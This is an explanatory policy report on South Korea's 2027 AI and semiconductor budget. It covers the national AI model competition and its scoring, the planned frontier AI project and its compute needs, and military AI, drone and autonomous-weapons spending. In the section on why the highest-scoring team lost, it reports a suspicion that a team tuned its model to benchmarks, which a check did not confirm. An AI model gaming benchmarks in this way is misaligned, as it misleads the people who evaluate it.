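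The state may spend more on safety than the 15.2 billion won. South Korea has had an AI Safety Institute since November 2024, as part of a government research institute with its own budget. The new model programme could also pay for safety tests of the model it produces.

The AI Basic Act, South Korea's general law on AI, came into force in January 2026. It requires companies to label certain AI-generated content and to manage the risks of AI in sensitive areas such as health care and hiring. 장's detailed account of the ministry's AI programmes includes no item for enforcing the law. The ministry may still have money for enforcement, since it could pay the officials who supervise companies from its ordinary running costs, but it did not include enforcement among the new or growing activities it announced.

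### A comparison with Japan

Japan's annual budget is a closer match for South Korea's than international totals for chip subsidies, which often mix grants with loans and tax credits and add up programmes that run for several years. For the fiscal year that began in April 2026, Japan's industry ministry planned to spend about 1.23 trillion yen, or roughly $8 billion, on chips and AI.

The Japanese amount does not include general spending on power lines and water. Without the 2.1 trillion won for infrastructure, South Korea's plan comes to 19.2 trillion won, or about $14.4 billion. On that basis, South Korea would spend nearly twice as much as Japan, though its economy is roughly half the size.

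The real gap is probably smaller, because the Korean amount covers every ministry while the Japanese one covers only the industry ministry, and Japan has often paid for chip factories through supplementary budgets. Japan's figure was nearly four times the previous year's, partly because the government had moved support from those supplementary budgets into the main one.

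## August 2025 to November 2026: the national AI model

The plan to spend 4.7 trillion won on a national AI model grew out of a competition that began in August 2025, when the science ministry chose five teams to develop Korean models. The ministry provided GPUs and data and planned to eliminate teams in stages until two were left. Three remained in November 2026. By then the ministry had also announced a much larger project, for which the 4.7 trillion won is intended. It is called "frontier AI" after frontier models, the most capable in the world at any given time.

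### Why the government wants its own model

South Koreans can already use American models over the internet and download Chinese ones for free. The government wants a Korean model too, mainly for security. Stan reported that Lee called such a model a national strategic asset in his November budget speech.

Vice science minister Ryu Je-myung said the government and Korean companies agreed that the AI race had entered a new phase in April 2026, when the American company Anthropic previewed its model Claude Mythos (Nam, 2026, *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*). Mythos is unusually good at finding weaknesses in software, and Anthropic offers its Mythos models only to organisations that apply for access. South Korea has no comparable model of its own, so a foreign company decides whether Korean banks and power plants can use one to check their defences.

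Ordinary users depend on foreign suppliers too. An American provider can raise its prices or withdraw a model, and it has to follow US export rules. A hospital that uses a foreign model over the internet may have to send patient data abroad. Manufacturers have similar worries about trade secrets, which matters because the government wants to turn the know-how of Korean chip, car and ship makers into AI tools.

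Language is a weaker reason to build a national model than it used to be, since the leading foreign models now write good Korean. A Korean developer can still give more weight to Korean law, history and customs when it chooses training data and tests.

### What makes a model "sovereign"

Anyone who has a model's parameters, also called its weights, can run the model on their own computers, and the developer cannot switch it off. If that counts as control, South Koreans already control a Chinese model that they run on a server in Seoul.

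The competition also required each team to train its own model from scratch, starting with random weights. Teams could use a published design, as most AI developers do. The companies, rather than the state, own the resulting models.

The ministry was less strict about chips. The teams train on Nvidia GPUs, although Upstage, a start-up, is working with the Korean chip designer FuriosaAI on hardware. If Nvidia stopped deliveries, the teams could keep running their existing models but would struggle to train larger ones. The state helps pay for training data, but the teams' models, like large models everywhere, also learn from huge amounts of foreign text.

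### Round one and the dispute over foreign parts

The five teams chosen in 2025 were led by LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage, Naver Cloud and NC AI, which belongs to the games company NCSoft. The ministry evaluated their first models in January 2026. LG's K-EXAONE ranked first on 10 of 13 benchmark tests with an average of 72 points, according to The Korea Times (2026).

A dispute over originality overshadowed the results. At the start of January the head of another AI company accused Upstage of building its model on one from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. Upstage showed its training records in public, and the accuser apologised. Critics also found that Naver Cloud had used a vision encoder from the Chinese company Alibaba's Qwen models. A vision encoder turns images into numbers that a language model can process. Naver Cloud replied that the encoder was a standard component and that it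 had developed the core of the model itself.

The ministry eliminated Naver Cloud for using the encoder's trained weights instead of training its own, and NC AI for its lower score.

The decision on Naver Cloud shows that the ministry's idea of sovereignty includes the ability to build a model as well as control over it. Naver Cloud had the encoder's weights, so Alibaba could not have stopped it from using them. But the company had not shown that it could build every part of a model without foreign help, which was the ability the competition was meant to develop.

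Two teams had dropped out instead of the planned one, so the ministry held an extra selection. Motif Technologies, a start-up with about 30 developers, joined in February.

### The four models of round two

By 31 July all four teams had published the weights of their new models. *750B 초거대부터 최대 처리 토큰 수 100만개까지…'독파모 4강' 스펙 비교* (서, 2026) compares the models' sizes. The last column of the table below gives their August scores on the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, an independent company. The index combines nine tests of knowledge, reasoning, coding and office work.

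| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Longest input, in tokens | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motif 3 (Motif) | 314 billion | 13 billion | 262,144 | 47 |
| Solar Open 2 (Upstage) | 250 billion | 15 billion | 1 million | 37 |
| A.X K2 (SK Telecom) | 688 billion | 33 billion | 262,144 | 35 |
| K-EXAONE 2.0 (LG) | 750 billion | 37 billion | 262,144 | 31 |

All four models use a design called mixture of experts, which divides a model into many sections and uses only a few of them for each token (a word or part of a word). K-EXAONE 2.0, for example, has 750 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. This makes it much cheaper to run, although the computer still has to hold all 750 billion in memory.

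The two smaller models beat the two larger ones. LG had more than tripled the size of its model since January. Lim Woo-hyung, co-head of LG AI Research, argued that small models could not close the gap with the world's leading companies, and that LG had to accept slower progress at this stage to learn to build large ones (안 and 서, 2026, *'국가대표 AI' 2차 관문 넘은 LG·SKT·업스테이지 "실사용·기술 경쟁력 높일 것*). He may be right in the long run, but in August the extra size had brought LG little benefit.

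The licences also differ. LG and SK Telecom chose Apache 2.0, a standard licence that lets anyone use, change and sell the software. Upstage allows the same but requires developers to begin the name of any model derived from its own with "Solar". Motif lets people use its model freely for study and non-commercial research, but companies need written permission to use it commercially.

### Why the highest-scoring team lost

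On 18 August the ministry eliminated Motif. Its model had ranked tenth in the world on the index and first among models from outside the United States and China, according to *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* (Lee, 2026).

The index counted for 25 of the competition's 100 points, a state agency's own benchmark for 15, expert reviews for 35 and user ratings for 25. If the ministry divided each index score by four, Motif's 16-point lead over LG on the index (47 to 31) would have been worth 4 points. The ministry reported the same 4-point gap between first and last place on all benchmarks combined.

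The gap between the first and last teams was 2.4 points in the expert reviews and 5 points in the user ratings. A team that came last in both could lose up to 7.4 points to a rival, more than enough to cancel Motif's lead. The ministry did not publish each team's scores, but Ryu said Motif had done somewhat worse on how usable and widely applicable its model was. Its restrictive licence may have counted against it.

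The other teams had achieved more in practice. SK Telecom already used its model in large commercial services, and Upstage had built its model into the internet portal Daum. The ministry praised LG for reliability and risk management.

Ryu also answered questions about fairness, according to 안 (2026), in *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침" [일문일답]*. Some people suspected that a team had tuned its model to the benchmark tests. The ministry asked Artificial Analysis to check, and the company found no evidence of systematic memorising. The ministry had also recruited members of the public to try the models. About 1,400 applied, the ministry drew 200 at random, and 185 took part. Their ratings counted for 10 points and did not change the outcome.

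Artificial Analysis overhauled its index a few weeks later. Its co-founder George Cameron said the overhaul had nothing to do with Motif's elimination (장, 2026, *한국 온 조지 카메론 AA 창업자 "AAII 개편, 모티프 독파모 탈락과 무관"*).

The scoring made sense for a competition to find models that Korean companies would use. It was less suited to finding the team most likely to catch up with the world's best models, which is the aim of the frontier AI project.

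### The final round

LG, SK Telecom and Upstage started the third round in September 2026. For this round the government is giving each team about 1,000 Nvidia B200 GPUs, up from about 768 in the first half of the year. Renting about 1,000 of them for six months would cost about 40 billion won per team.

The round runs until the end of January 2027, and the ministry plans to choose the final two teams in mid-February, according to 이 (2026), in *정부, 4.7조 '프론티어 AI' 12월 공모…내년 2월 출자 대상 뽑는다*. 박 (2026), in *업스테이지·LG·SKT, '독파모' 최종 단계 진출…내년 초 2개팀 선정*, also expected the choice early in 2027, but Nam's report gave the date as the end of 2026.

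Under the original plan, each finalist would receive 1,000 GPUs throughout 2027. Ryu said the finalists could either apply to join the frontier AI project or concentrate on models for particular industries.

### How far behind the Korean models are

The competition's target is at least 95 per cent of the performance of the best models released worldwide in the previous six months, and no Korean team is close to reaching it.

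Motif came closest, with an early version of its model scoring 44 on the index in July, level with V4 Pro from the Chinese company DeepSeek, according to 서 (2026), in *'독파모' 참여 모티프 "글로벌 AI 평가서 오픈소스 3위권 진입*. Two other Chinese open-weight models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2, scored higher than both. Motif estimated that it was three to five months behind the world's leaders. The three teams still in the competition scored between 31 and 37 in August, roughly 7 to 13 points behind DeepSeek.

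Comparisons with later models are harder because Artificial Analysis keeps making its index more difficult. LG's first K-EXAONE scored 32 in January 2026. The same model scored 22 on the version used in August, according to Artificial Analysis' *K-EXAONE vs K2-V2*, and 14 on a later version. The Korean models' August scores would probably also be lower on the newer tests.

The leading American model in November 2026 was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, with 65 points on the version of the index then in use. A Korean model would have needed about 62 points to reach 95 per cent of that. The first K-EXAONE's score of 14 overstates the gap, because K-EXAONE 2.0 scored 9 points higher on the August version.

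Moonshot, the Chinese company behind Kimi K3, had a newer model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, by the start of December, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026). The three Korean finalists are therefore far behind the best American models and clearly behind the best Chinese ones, including models that anyone can download.

### The frontier AI project

Ryu said the ministry had asked companies and experts whether giving each team more GPUs would be enough to catch up. They agreed that South Korea had to concentrate its resources instead of dividing them, according to 안 (2026), in *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진" [일문일답]*. Some of those companies were likely candidates for the money.

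The new project differs from the competition in several ways:

| | Competition | Frontier AI project |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs | About 1,000 per team | 10,000 for the project |
| State support | Use of GPUs and data | Equity investment |
| Private money | No matching requirement announced | Companies must match the state's investment |
| Target | 95% of the best recent models | Close to the top Chinese open models |
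| Selection | Teams drop out in stages | Open call, then a choice of companies |

Ryu called it unrealistic to try to match American companies, given their enormous capital. He thought South Korea could come close to the best Chinese models with about 5 trillion won from the state and a corresponding amount from companies. The ministry has not yet set an exact performance target.

As of October, the government had not decided who would own and run the project. One option is a new special purpose company that the state and several AI developers would own together. The state-owned Korea Development Bank will review the finances because the government is buying equity.

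The exact amounts for GPUs, data and specialists total 4.675 trillion won, which is why some officials and reporters use 4.6 trillion instead of 4.7 trillion.

서 reported that the 800 billion won for data would pay for about 1 trillion tokens of high-quality material. That is 0.8 won per token, or roughly 100,000 won ($80) for the text of a long book. Leading developers train their models on tens of trillions of tokens, so the project will have to get most of its text more cheaply. At this price, the government probably means material that experts write or check, such as worked solutions to technical problems.

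Only about 0.5 per cent of the money is for people. The companies would have to pay most of the researchers themselves, and good researchers can earn far more abroad.

### What 10,000 GPUs can do

Developers measure the size of a training run by the number of calculations it takes. California's frontier AI law applies to models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train.

A B200 can perform about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. In practice a chip spends much of its time waiting for data from memory or from other chips, so 40 per cent of the maximum is a reasonable assumption. With 10,000 of these chips:

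10,000 × 2.25 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 9 × 10¹⁸ operations a second

10²⁶ ÷ (9 × 10¹⁸) = about 11.1 million seconds, or 129 days

The government plans to buy chips of the newer Vera Rubin class, which can perform up to 35 × 10¹⁵ operations a second with 4-bit numbers. At that speed, the same run would take about 8 days. The B200 figure is for 16-bit numbers, which are slower to calculate with. Because 4-bit numbers are less precise, developers do at least part of the training with longer ones. At half the maximum speed, which is typical for 8-bit numbers, the run would take about 17 days. With mostly 16-bit numbers it would take longer, but still less than the 129 days on B200s.

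A smaller example shows what the extra GPUs would change for a Korean team. Training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token. Suppose a team trains a model with 37 billion active parameters, as many as K-EXAONE 2.0, on 30 trillion tokens:

6 × 37 billion × 30 trillion = about 6.7 × 10²⁴ operations

With 1,000 B200s this would take about 86 days, nearly half of a six-month round. If the result was disappointing, the team would barely have time to try again. With 10,000 B200s it would take less than 9 days, and even less with Vera Rubin chips.

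The project could not use all 10,000 GPUs for one training run all year, because developers also need them for experiments, for practice on tasks after the main training, and for running the finished model. But computing power is unlikely to be the main obstacle to matching the Chinese open models. Motif says it reached DeepSeek's level in five months with about 700 GPUs.

### The case against a national model

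If Motif could draw level with a leading Chinese model using 30 developers and 700 GPUs, the government may not need to spend 4.7 trillion won to come close to one. Supporters can reply that matching a rival's current model is easier than keeping up with its next ones. But Motif's result suggests that a good team matters at least as much as the number of chips, and the government plans to spend 82 per cent of the money on chips.

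South Korea could also save most of the money by adapting a Chinese open model. Even if the project succeeds, its model will be close to what Chinese companies already give away. The best argument for building one anyway is that those companies may stop releasing new models. Models already downloaded would keep working, but nobody outside China can make a company publish its next one. South Korea's government would also hesitate to use a Chinese model in its most sensitive systems, because it cannot check how the developer trained it. These are good reasons to have a Korean model for defence and other sensitive government work, but they are less convincing for ordinary office software, where a company can switch to another model if its supplier lets it down.

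Demand is another worry. After parliament passed the budget, 김 (2026), in *AI에 9.4조원 쏟는 정부…업계 "국산 AI 구매·활용도 중요*, asked people in industry and universities what the AI money would achieve. Ko Byoung-chul, a computer scientist at Keimyung University, wanted the government to become the first customer of Korean AI companies, many of which have good technology but cannot win customers because they have no sales record. He warned that state-built public chatbots could take business away from these companies, and suggested that public bodies buy commercial Korean services instead.

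The free "AI for Everyone" service partly follows this advice, because private companies run it with Korean models. But the service may make it harder for start-ups to sell their own chatbots.

Others worried about who would miss out. Chae Hyo-geun, vice chairman of an association of IT service companies, said the budget contained little that software firms would notice. Ko proposed reserving some of the state's GPUs for small companies and university laboratories. Kim Kee-eung, a professor at the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology (KAIST), feared that the effort to catch up would leave too little for young researchers working on new ideas. These concerns apply especially to the frontier AI project, which is designed to concentrate money.

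The PPP objected to how the government was choosing winners. In October, PPP lawmaker Park Jeong-ha described the project as a 16 trillion won venture, with 5 trillion from the state and 11 trillion from private investors. He feared that a company of that size would give a privileged group a monopoly and that the government would pressure businesses to invest, according to 서 (2026), in *[2026 국감] 배경훈 "프론티어 AI, 대통령 지시 아냐…SPC 설립도 미확정*.

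Science minister Bae Kyung-hoon replied that the open call and the equity stake were meant to prevent favouritism. The ministry had first considered giving the project to the competition's two finalists, but changed the plan because giving 10,000 GPUs to so few companies would have looked like special treatment. The open call gives other companies a chance, including Motif and Naver Cloud. The state would still concentrate its money on a small group, because the project depends on doing so.

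Park also asked who had decided on the project. Bae said he had proposed it himself and discussed it with the budget authorities and the presidential office, but that officials had not kept minutes of every meeting, according to 서 (2026), in *[2026 국감] 배경훈 부총리 "4.6조 프론티어 AI, 내가 발제…청와대·재정당국과 논의*. He later offered to let Park's office read the first budget draft but not keep a copy. This leaves parliament with little documentation for judging a new programme of this size.

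Companies lacked information too. In mid-October, *4.7조 쏟는 프론티어 AI, 청사진은 아직···기업 참여 유인 어디에* (유, 2026) criticised the ministry for announcing the amount before explaining how it would choose companies or what they would gain by taking part. The ministry planned to open applications in December, as soon as parliament had approved the money, and to choose the companies in February 2027 at the earliest. LG, SK Telecom and Upstage would therefore have to prepare their bids, including matching private money, while still competing for the last two places in the old programme.

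## September to December 2026: AI in the armed forces

In his November budget speech, President Lee promised to turn the military into a "smart, elite force" that combines crewed and uncrewed systems based on AI, robots and drones, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *South Korea to double spending on AI and chips in 2027*. He asked for 73.3 trillion won for defence, 8.2 per cent more than in 2026. In December parliament approved 72.66 trillion won ($54.7 billion), a 7.3 per cent increase. The defence ministry's main AI programme receives about 1 per cent of the approved budget.

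### How people and machines share the work

In a combined system, machines do some of a unit's tasks, often the most dangerous ones, and soldiers do the rest. In July 2026 the army began testing squads of soldiers, drones, legged robots and self-driving vehicles in the northeastern province of Gangwon, according to the OECD's *South Korean Army Tests AI-Enabled Manned-Unmanned Combat Squads* (2026).

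The guard system on the border with North Korea is a simpler example that has been in use for years. It works in three steps:

1. Cameras and sensors on the fence detect movement and raise an alarm.
2. A soldier in a control room looks at the pictures and judges whether the cause is a person, an animal or the wind.
3. If it could be a person, the commander sends a patrol.

AI helps mainly with the second step. If software can filter out false alarms, fewer soldiers can watch the same length of fence.

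On 1 January 2022 a man climbed the border fence and crossed into North Korea. Cameras filmed him and the alarm went off, but the soldiers on watch did not notice him on their screens, and the patrol that went to check found nothing wrong. Software that recognises people might have detected him, but it would not have corrected the patrol's mistake.

The government proposed 50 billion won to upgrade this system in 2027, according to *국방비, 73조⋯KF-21 예산 두배·핵잠 예산 첫 반영* (최, 2026). The military already uses AI for border surveillance and in the army's tactical command network. In a paper for the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network, Choi (2026) expects AI to be central to the next command system that South Korea shares with the United States.

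Some attack drones combine all three steps in one machine. A medium-sized model that Korean Air has shown uses automatic target recognition, which compares camera images with the kinds of target the software was trained to recognize. Bizhankook reported that the drone can identify and strike targets autonomously. A person still decides to launch it, but may not check the target again before the drone hits it.

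### From 73.3 trillion won to 72.66 trillion

Parliament cut 814.4 billion won from the defence proposal and added 192.6 billion (함, 2026, *하사 1호봉 월 보수 300만원 수준으로... 내년 국방예산 사상 첫 70조원 돌파*). More than half of the cuts came from lowering the assumed exchange rate from 1,490 to 1,360 won per dollar, which saved 468.9 billion won (이, 2026, *내년 국방예산 72조6559억 확정, 사상 첫 '70조 시대' 열고 핵잠·KF-21·AI 전력 본격화*). At a saving of 130 won per dollar, that implies about $3.6 billion of spending in dollars.

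The military can still buy the same foreign weapons with the smaller amount. Excluding the exchange rate effect, parliament's net cut was about 153 billion won, or 0.2 per cent of the proposal.

Nearly half of the added money, 92.5 billion won, is for moving air force units out of Gwangju to make room for the southwestern chip cluster. The fighter wing there will move temporarily to bases in Yecheon, Seosan and Chungju, according to The Korea Herald's *2027 defense budget to rise 7.3%, surpassing 70 tr-won mark* (2026). The defence budget therefore covers part of the cost of preparing a site for Samsung and SK hynix.

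The ministry also changed how it calculates the defence total, which now includes the cost of running conscription, among other things. The Ministry of National Defense's *Status of the defense budget over the last 5 years* puts the 2026 budget at 65.9 trillion won on the old measure and 67.7 trillion on the new one. The 7.3 per cent rise compares two years on the new measure, so the change does not inflate it. With the same growth, the budget on the old measure would also have passed 70 trillion won for the first time, reaching about 70.7 trillion.

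Defence spending grows more slowly than total expenditure, which rises by 13.3 per cent, so the military's share of the budget falls from 9.3 to 8.8 per cent.

South Korea also wants to raise defence spending to 3.5 per cent of GDP by 2035, as the Trump administration has demanded of American allies. The defence ministry's 2027 budget proposal would have brought it to 2.33 per cent, up from 2.28 per cent in 2026, according to The Korea Times' *Defense ministry seeks 8.2% budget increase for 2027 amid OPCON transition* (2026). The chip boom makes the target more expensive by raising GDP. At the GDP the government expects for 2027, 3.5 per cent would be about 110 trillion won.

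### What AI and drones receive

The table compares the budgets for the new technology and two large weapons programmes, in billions of won. The first four rows show the amounts parliament approved, and the last two show the amounts proposed in September.

| Programme | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| AI and combined crewed and uncrewed systems | 496.8 | 721.3 |
| Drones and defences against drones | about 679 | 774.6 |
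| Chips for weapons | New | 56.5 |
| Trials of physical AI | New | 28.5 |
| Production of KF-21 fighters | 1,400 | 3,300 |
| Nuclear-powered submarine | New | 96.6 |

The KF-21 is a South Korean fighter jet. The air force is due to receive the first 40 by 2028 and another 80, which can also attack ground targets with Korean missiles, by 2032. The 1.9 trillion won increase for the KF-21 is more than the 2027 budget for AI and drones. The submarine costs little so far because the government does not expect to launch the first one until the mid-2030s.

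Pay is a much larger expense than any of these. Personnel spending was 23.7 trillion won in 2026, about 36 per cent of the defence budget on the old measure and 33 times what the AI programme will receive in 2027.

The physical AI trials will test machines that move supplies, guard bases and handle dangerous materials, jobs that take up many soldiers. The drone funding includes 67.3 billion won for training soldiers to fly drones and 15.1 billion won for research on swarms, groups of drones that coordinate their movements. Parliament raised the swarm funding from the 0.1 billion won the government had requested.

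The ministry had requested 772.7 billion won for the AI programme as a whole, according to MLex's *South Korean defense ministry to spend 55% more on AI, new tech* (2026). Parliament approved 6.7 per cent less than that, while it cut the total defence budget by less than 1 per cent.

Officials also published other totals for similar spending. 최 reported that investment in AI, robots and drones would rise from 0.8 trillion won to 1.2 trillion, including 169.9 billion for robots that find and remove explosives. 손 (2026), in *정부, K-드론 키운다…3691억→6015억 '마중물'*, reported that the budget ministry put drones and counter-drone systems at 601.5 billion won, up from 369.1 billion. Drone spending grows by 63 per cent in the budget ministry's proposal and by 14 per cent in the defence ministry's final count. The two ministries evidently group the programmes differently, so the growth rates are less informative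 than the amounts for particular projects.

The main amounts the ministry announced are for equipment, trials and training, not for data or computing centres. Military computing exists on a small scale. The ministry's computing agency, 국방전산정보원, built a chatbot for finance staff that runs on the agency's own GPUs with a small open-source model. It answered 90 per cent of test questions correctly, and the agency is aiming for 95 per cent. Finance staff can check a doubtful answer against the rules, but a similar error rate would be far more serious in a weapon, because a soldier with seconds to identify a target often has no second source.

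### Is this part of the 21.3 trillion won?

Most of the defence budget is clearly separate from the 21.3 trillion won for AI and semiconductors. In his speech, Lee presented defence spending separately from the three megaprojects, according to 이's transcript. Fighters, submarines and soldiers' pay are unrelated to those projects.

A small part of the defence ministry's proposed AI programme may also be counted in the 21.3 trillion won. Defence is one of the eight fields in which the government plans to test physical AI, so the military trials may count towards the 0.5 trillion won for all eight. The megaprojects also include chips for weapons. The new defence budget lines for the trials and chips total 85 billion won, or 0.4 per cent of the 21.3 trillion. Even the ministry's whole proposed AI programme, at 772.7 billion won, would make up less than 4 per cent.

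The Korea Times reported that the ministry planned to spend 21.3 trillion won on capabilities for taking over wartime command from the United States, up from 18.6 trillion in 2026. The AI and chip budget is also 21.3 trillion won by coincidence, but it rose from 10.8 trillion, so it must be a separate sum.

### Fewer conscripts

South Korean men have to do military service, but falling birth rates mean there are fewer of them each year. 송 (2026), in *드론 30배 늘리면 병력도 줄까…'소총 대신 조종기' 軍이 바뀐다*, gave the ministry's figures for the number available to serve:

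| Year | Men available |
|---|---|
| 2019 | 332,000 |
| 2022 | 257,000 |
| 2035 (forecast) | 228,000 |
| 2043 (forecast) | 120,000 |

Most conscripts serve for 18 months. If every available man served that long, the military would have about 385,000 conscripts at a time with the 2022 intake and only 180,000 with the 2043 intake. The 2043 forecast is fairly reliable because most of the men who will be called up that year have already been born.

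The ministry is drawing up a plan for a defence workforce of about 500,000 in 2040, including civilians and standing reservists. It wants to reduce the share of enlisted soldiers from 60 to 37 per cent and raise the share of officers and non-commissioned officers from 40 to 63 per cent. The number of standing reservists will rise from 3,700 to 7,000 in 2027.

Machines will not replace soldiers one for one. As 송 pointed out, a large drone needs people to fly it, operate its sensors, analyze its images, repair it and protect its radio links. Many of these jobs take too long to learn during a conscript's 18 months of service, so the ministry wants more career soldiers.

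The reform therefore also raises pay. The lowest-ranking sergeants will earn about 3 million won ($2,260) a month in 2027, after a 5.9 per cent rise in basic pay for junior officers and sergeants. New sergeants on short contracts will receive a bonus of 12 million won, up from 10 million, and the state will add up to 300,000 won a month to their savings for three years.

The military will still have to compete for technical staff with companies such as Samsung, which can pay a good programmer far more. South Korean industry was short of about 40,000 technical workers at the end of 2024, including 6,561 in software.

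### North Korea and recent wars

North Korea has recently tested a guided torpedo and an intermediate-range hypersonic missile and claimed that both use AI, Hürriyet Daily News reported. It also showed many kinds of drones at an exhibition in 2026, according to *드론·대드론에 8000억…한국군 중복투자 우려* (박, 2026). The claims about AI are hard to check, but North Korea's drones are a threat even without AI. In December 2022 five simple North Korean drones crossed the border, one of them flew over northern Seoul, and the South Korean military failed to shoot any down.

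In Ukraine, cheap drones have found and destroyed tanks, guns and supply vehicles that cost many times more. The thousands of troops North Korea has sent to fight for Russia since 2024 have learned this first-hand.

In response, South Korea's defence ministry announced a new drone policy on 26 June 2026. It plans to buy more than 20,000 low-cost drones, mainly for short-range reconnaissance and attack, and to add long-range attack drones and AI-controlled swarms later, according to *국방부, 드론 2만 대 확보·50만 드론 전사 양성…AI 군집드론·자폭무인기 전력화* (김, 2026). The ministry wants every unit to use drones, not just specialists. Defence minister Ahn Gyu-back said all soldiers would learn to operate a drone like a second personal weapon.

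The policy's target of "500,000 drone warriors" means that 500,000 service members would learn to fly a drone. The ministry plans to buy about 60,000 commercial drones for the training, or about one for every eight people. Choi misread the target as 500,000 war drones.

### Wartime command

In peacetime South Korea commands its own forces, but in a war an American general would lead the combined South Korean and US forces. Lee wants a South Korean general to take over before his presidency ends in 2030. The two countries have agreed that South Korea must first be able to lead the combined forces and respond to North Korean missiles, among other requirements.

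The ministry asked for 12.17 trillion won for this purpose in 2027, according to *South Korea's defence budget to exceed USD50 billion for first time* by Nishanth P and Sankar. Parliament approved 11.92 trillion for the command transfer and "self-reliant defence", 32 per cent more than in 2026. This must be a narrower count than The Korea Times' 21.3 trillion.

The money pays for the KF-21, the submarine, better radios between aircraft and ground troops, a new intelligence network for the combined command, reconnaissance drones and long-range air defence missiles. AI can help a commander sort through incoming reports, but most of this spending is on equipment that South Korea would need even without AI. The command transfer therefore explains the rise in the whole defence budget better than it explains the AI programme.

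### What the military has bought and tested

The military has made the most progress with simple machines and support work. It has bought 180 Warmate drones from Poland. These loitering munitions, which Ukraine also uses, circle over an area until an operator finds a target, then dive into it and explode.

In July 2026 South Korea's arms procurement agency chose Hanwha Aerospace's Arion-SMET as the army's multipurpose robot vehicle. It can carry supplies, scout ahead and bring back wounded soldiers, according to the OECD's *South Korea Selects Hanwha Aerospace for Military AI Unmanned Ground Vehicle Project* (2026). Hwang (2026) reported in April, in *South Korean Army seeks to adopt AI, robotics in combat support*, that the army also wants AI and robots for maintenance, logistics and medical units. Mistakes in these jobs are usually less dangerous than mistakes with weapons.

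More advanced systems are still in development. Korean Air has built an experimental stealth drone meant to fly alongside crewed fighters. It is due to fly in formation with a crewed propeller aircraft by 2027. The air force hopes to have uncrewed combat aircraft by the 2030s, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Air Force to Secure Collaborative Unmanned Combat Aircraft by 2030s*.

South Korea still depends on foreign parts for some of this technology. The engine in Korean Air's experimental drone comes from Ukraine, and the 2027 budget includes 9 billion won to start developing advanced Korean aircraft engines. Korea Aerospace Industries, which makes the KF-21, is leading a five-year, 95.3 billion won project to develop Korean AI chips and control systems for military drones and satellites, according to the OECD's *South Korea Develops Domestic AI Semiconductors for Autonomous Military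 Drones* (2026). A drone needs such a chip on board to recognise targets after an enemy jams its radio link.

### Delays, cuts and duplication

In September Yoo Yong-won, a PPP member of parliament's defence committee, criticised the government for moving too slowly on uncrewed systems. Financial News' *Homegrown Unmanned Systems Neglected* (2026) used budget documents that the procurement agency had given him to compare what the agency requested with what the government included in its proposal. In billions of won:

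| Project | Requested | Proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Loitering munitions from abroad | 40.3 | 38.4 |
| Drones for watching the coast | 43.4 | 0.24 |
| Drones that fire rifles | 10.3 | 4.3 |
| Arion-SMET robot vehicle | 8.8 | 0.35 |

Critics told the newspaper that the government was neglecting South Korean manufacturers. The foreign weapons received 95 per cent of the requested money, and the Korean robot vehicle 4 per cent.

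The cuts are easier to defend for the coastal and rifle drones, which were late because they had not met the military's performance requirements. Funding them on the original schedule would not have fixed that. The cut to the vehicle is harder to defend because the agency had already chosen it. But it did so only in July, shortly before the government finished its budget, so officials may have expected to spend little on the vehicle in 2027. The delay still matters to Hanwha because the army is planning a follow-up project worth about 500 billion won, ten times the size of the first.

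The ministry's June drone policy addresses some of these complaints in general terms. In it, the ministry promises faster purchases of civilian technology, a Korean certification system for military drones and a new defence drone headquarters to help all the services use them. Officials also want to buy more Korean drones to help small manufacturers survive competition from cheaper Chinese products, according to 손. But faster purchasing leaves less time for testing, which can expose problems before the military commits to a product, as it did with the coastal and rifle drones.

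In November, 박 warned that the services were adding many types of drones, some with similar functions, and could pay twice for the same capability. Different models also need different spare parts, training and control systems.

One solution would be to control several types of drone from a single military smartphone. Samsung has supplied tactical phones to the US Army since 2018, but the South Korean military has been slow to adopt them because of security concerns, according to Edaily. The 2027 budget also funds work on a common control system for military drones. The system would make the drones easier to use together, but would also give an enemy one especially valuable target for jamming or hacking.

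### Human control of AI weapons

South Korea's AI Basic Act does not cover AI that the military develops and uses only for defence or national security. The duties it imposes on developers of high-risk civilian AI therefore do not apply to a drone that recognises targets.

South Korea's international commitments are more specific. In September 2024 it hosted a summit in Seoul on responsible military AI, where about 60 countries, including South Korea, endorsed the *Blueprint for Action*. The *Blueprint* states that humans remain responsible for the use and effects of military AI and cannot transfer that responsibility to machines. It also calls for "appropriate" human involvement, including human judgement and control over the use of force, and for countries to keep humans in control of all actions critical to a decision to use nuclear weapons.

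South Korea has also endorsed a declaration on military AI that the United States launched in 2023. Countries that endorse it should train the people who use military AI systems, test the systems thoroughly and be able to switch them off if they behave in unintended ways. Neither document is legally binding.

The main difficulty is the word "appropriate". The US Defense Department's rules similarly require that commanders and operators be able to exercise appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force. As 송 explained, this does not require a person to approve every attack. The amount of human involvement can depend on the weapon and the mission.

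Two very different systems could therefore meet the same standard. In one, a drone sends a picture to a soldier, who confirms the target before the drone attacks. The soldier has a chance to notice that the target is an ambulance, but the system fails if the enemy jams the radio link. In the other, a commander chooses an area and a type of target, then launches the drone and lets it select a vehicle without further approval. This system keeps working under jamming, which is a major reason armies want it, but nobody corrects its mistakes in target recognition.

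The choice will become more urgent as the military adds drone swarms, because one operator cannot carefully check the targets of dozens of drones at once. After the command transfer, the South Korean general leading the combined forces will have to decide how much autonomy such weapons should have in a war on the peninsula.

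## 2 November 2026: the speech and the claim that the spending will raise growth

On 2 November 2026, President Lee asked lawmakers to approve the 21.3 trillion won, which they had known about for two months. In his speech, he said the government would "boldly invest in AI and future growth engines" to raise the economy's growth potential, according to The Korea Herald.

### A speech about growth and inequality

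Lee began with the recovery since he took office, then turned to the people it had left behind. After explaining the Future Fund, he went through the budget by subject. He started with welfare, then covered young people, small shops and the regions, then AI and chips, and then energy, defence and public safety.

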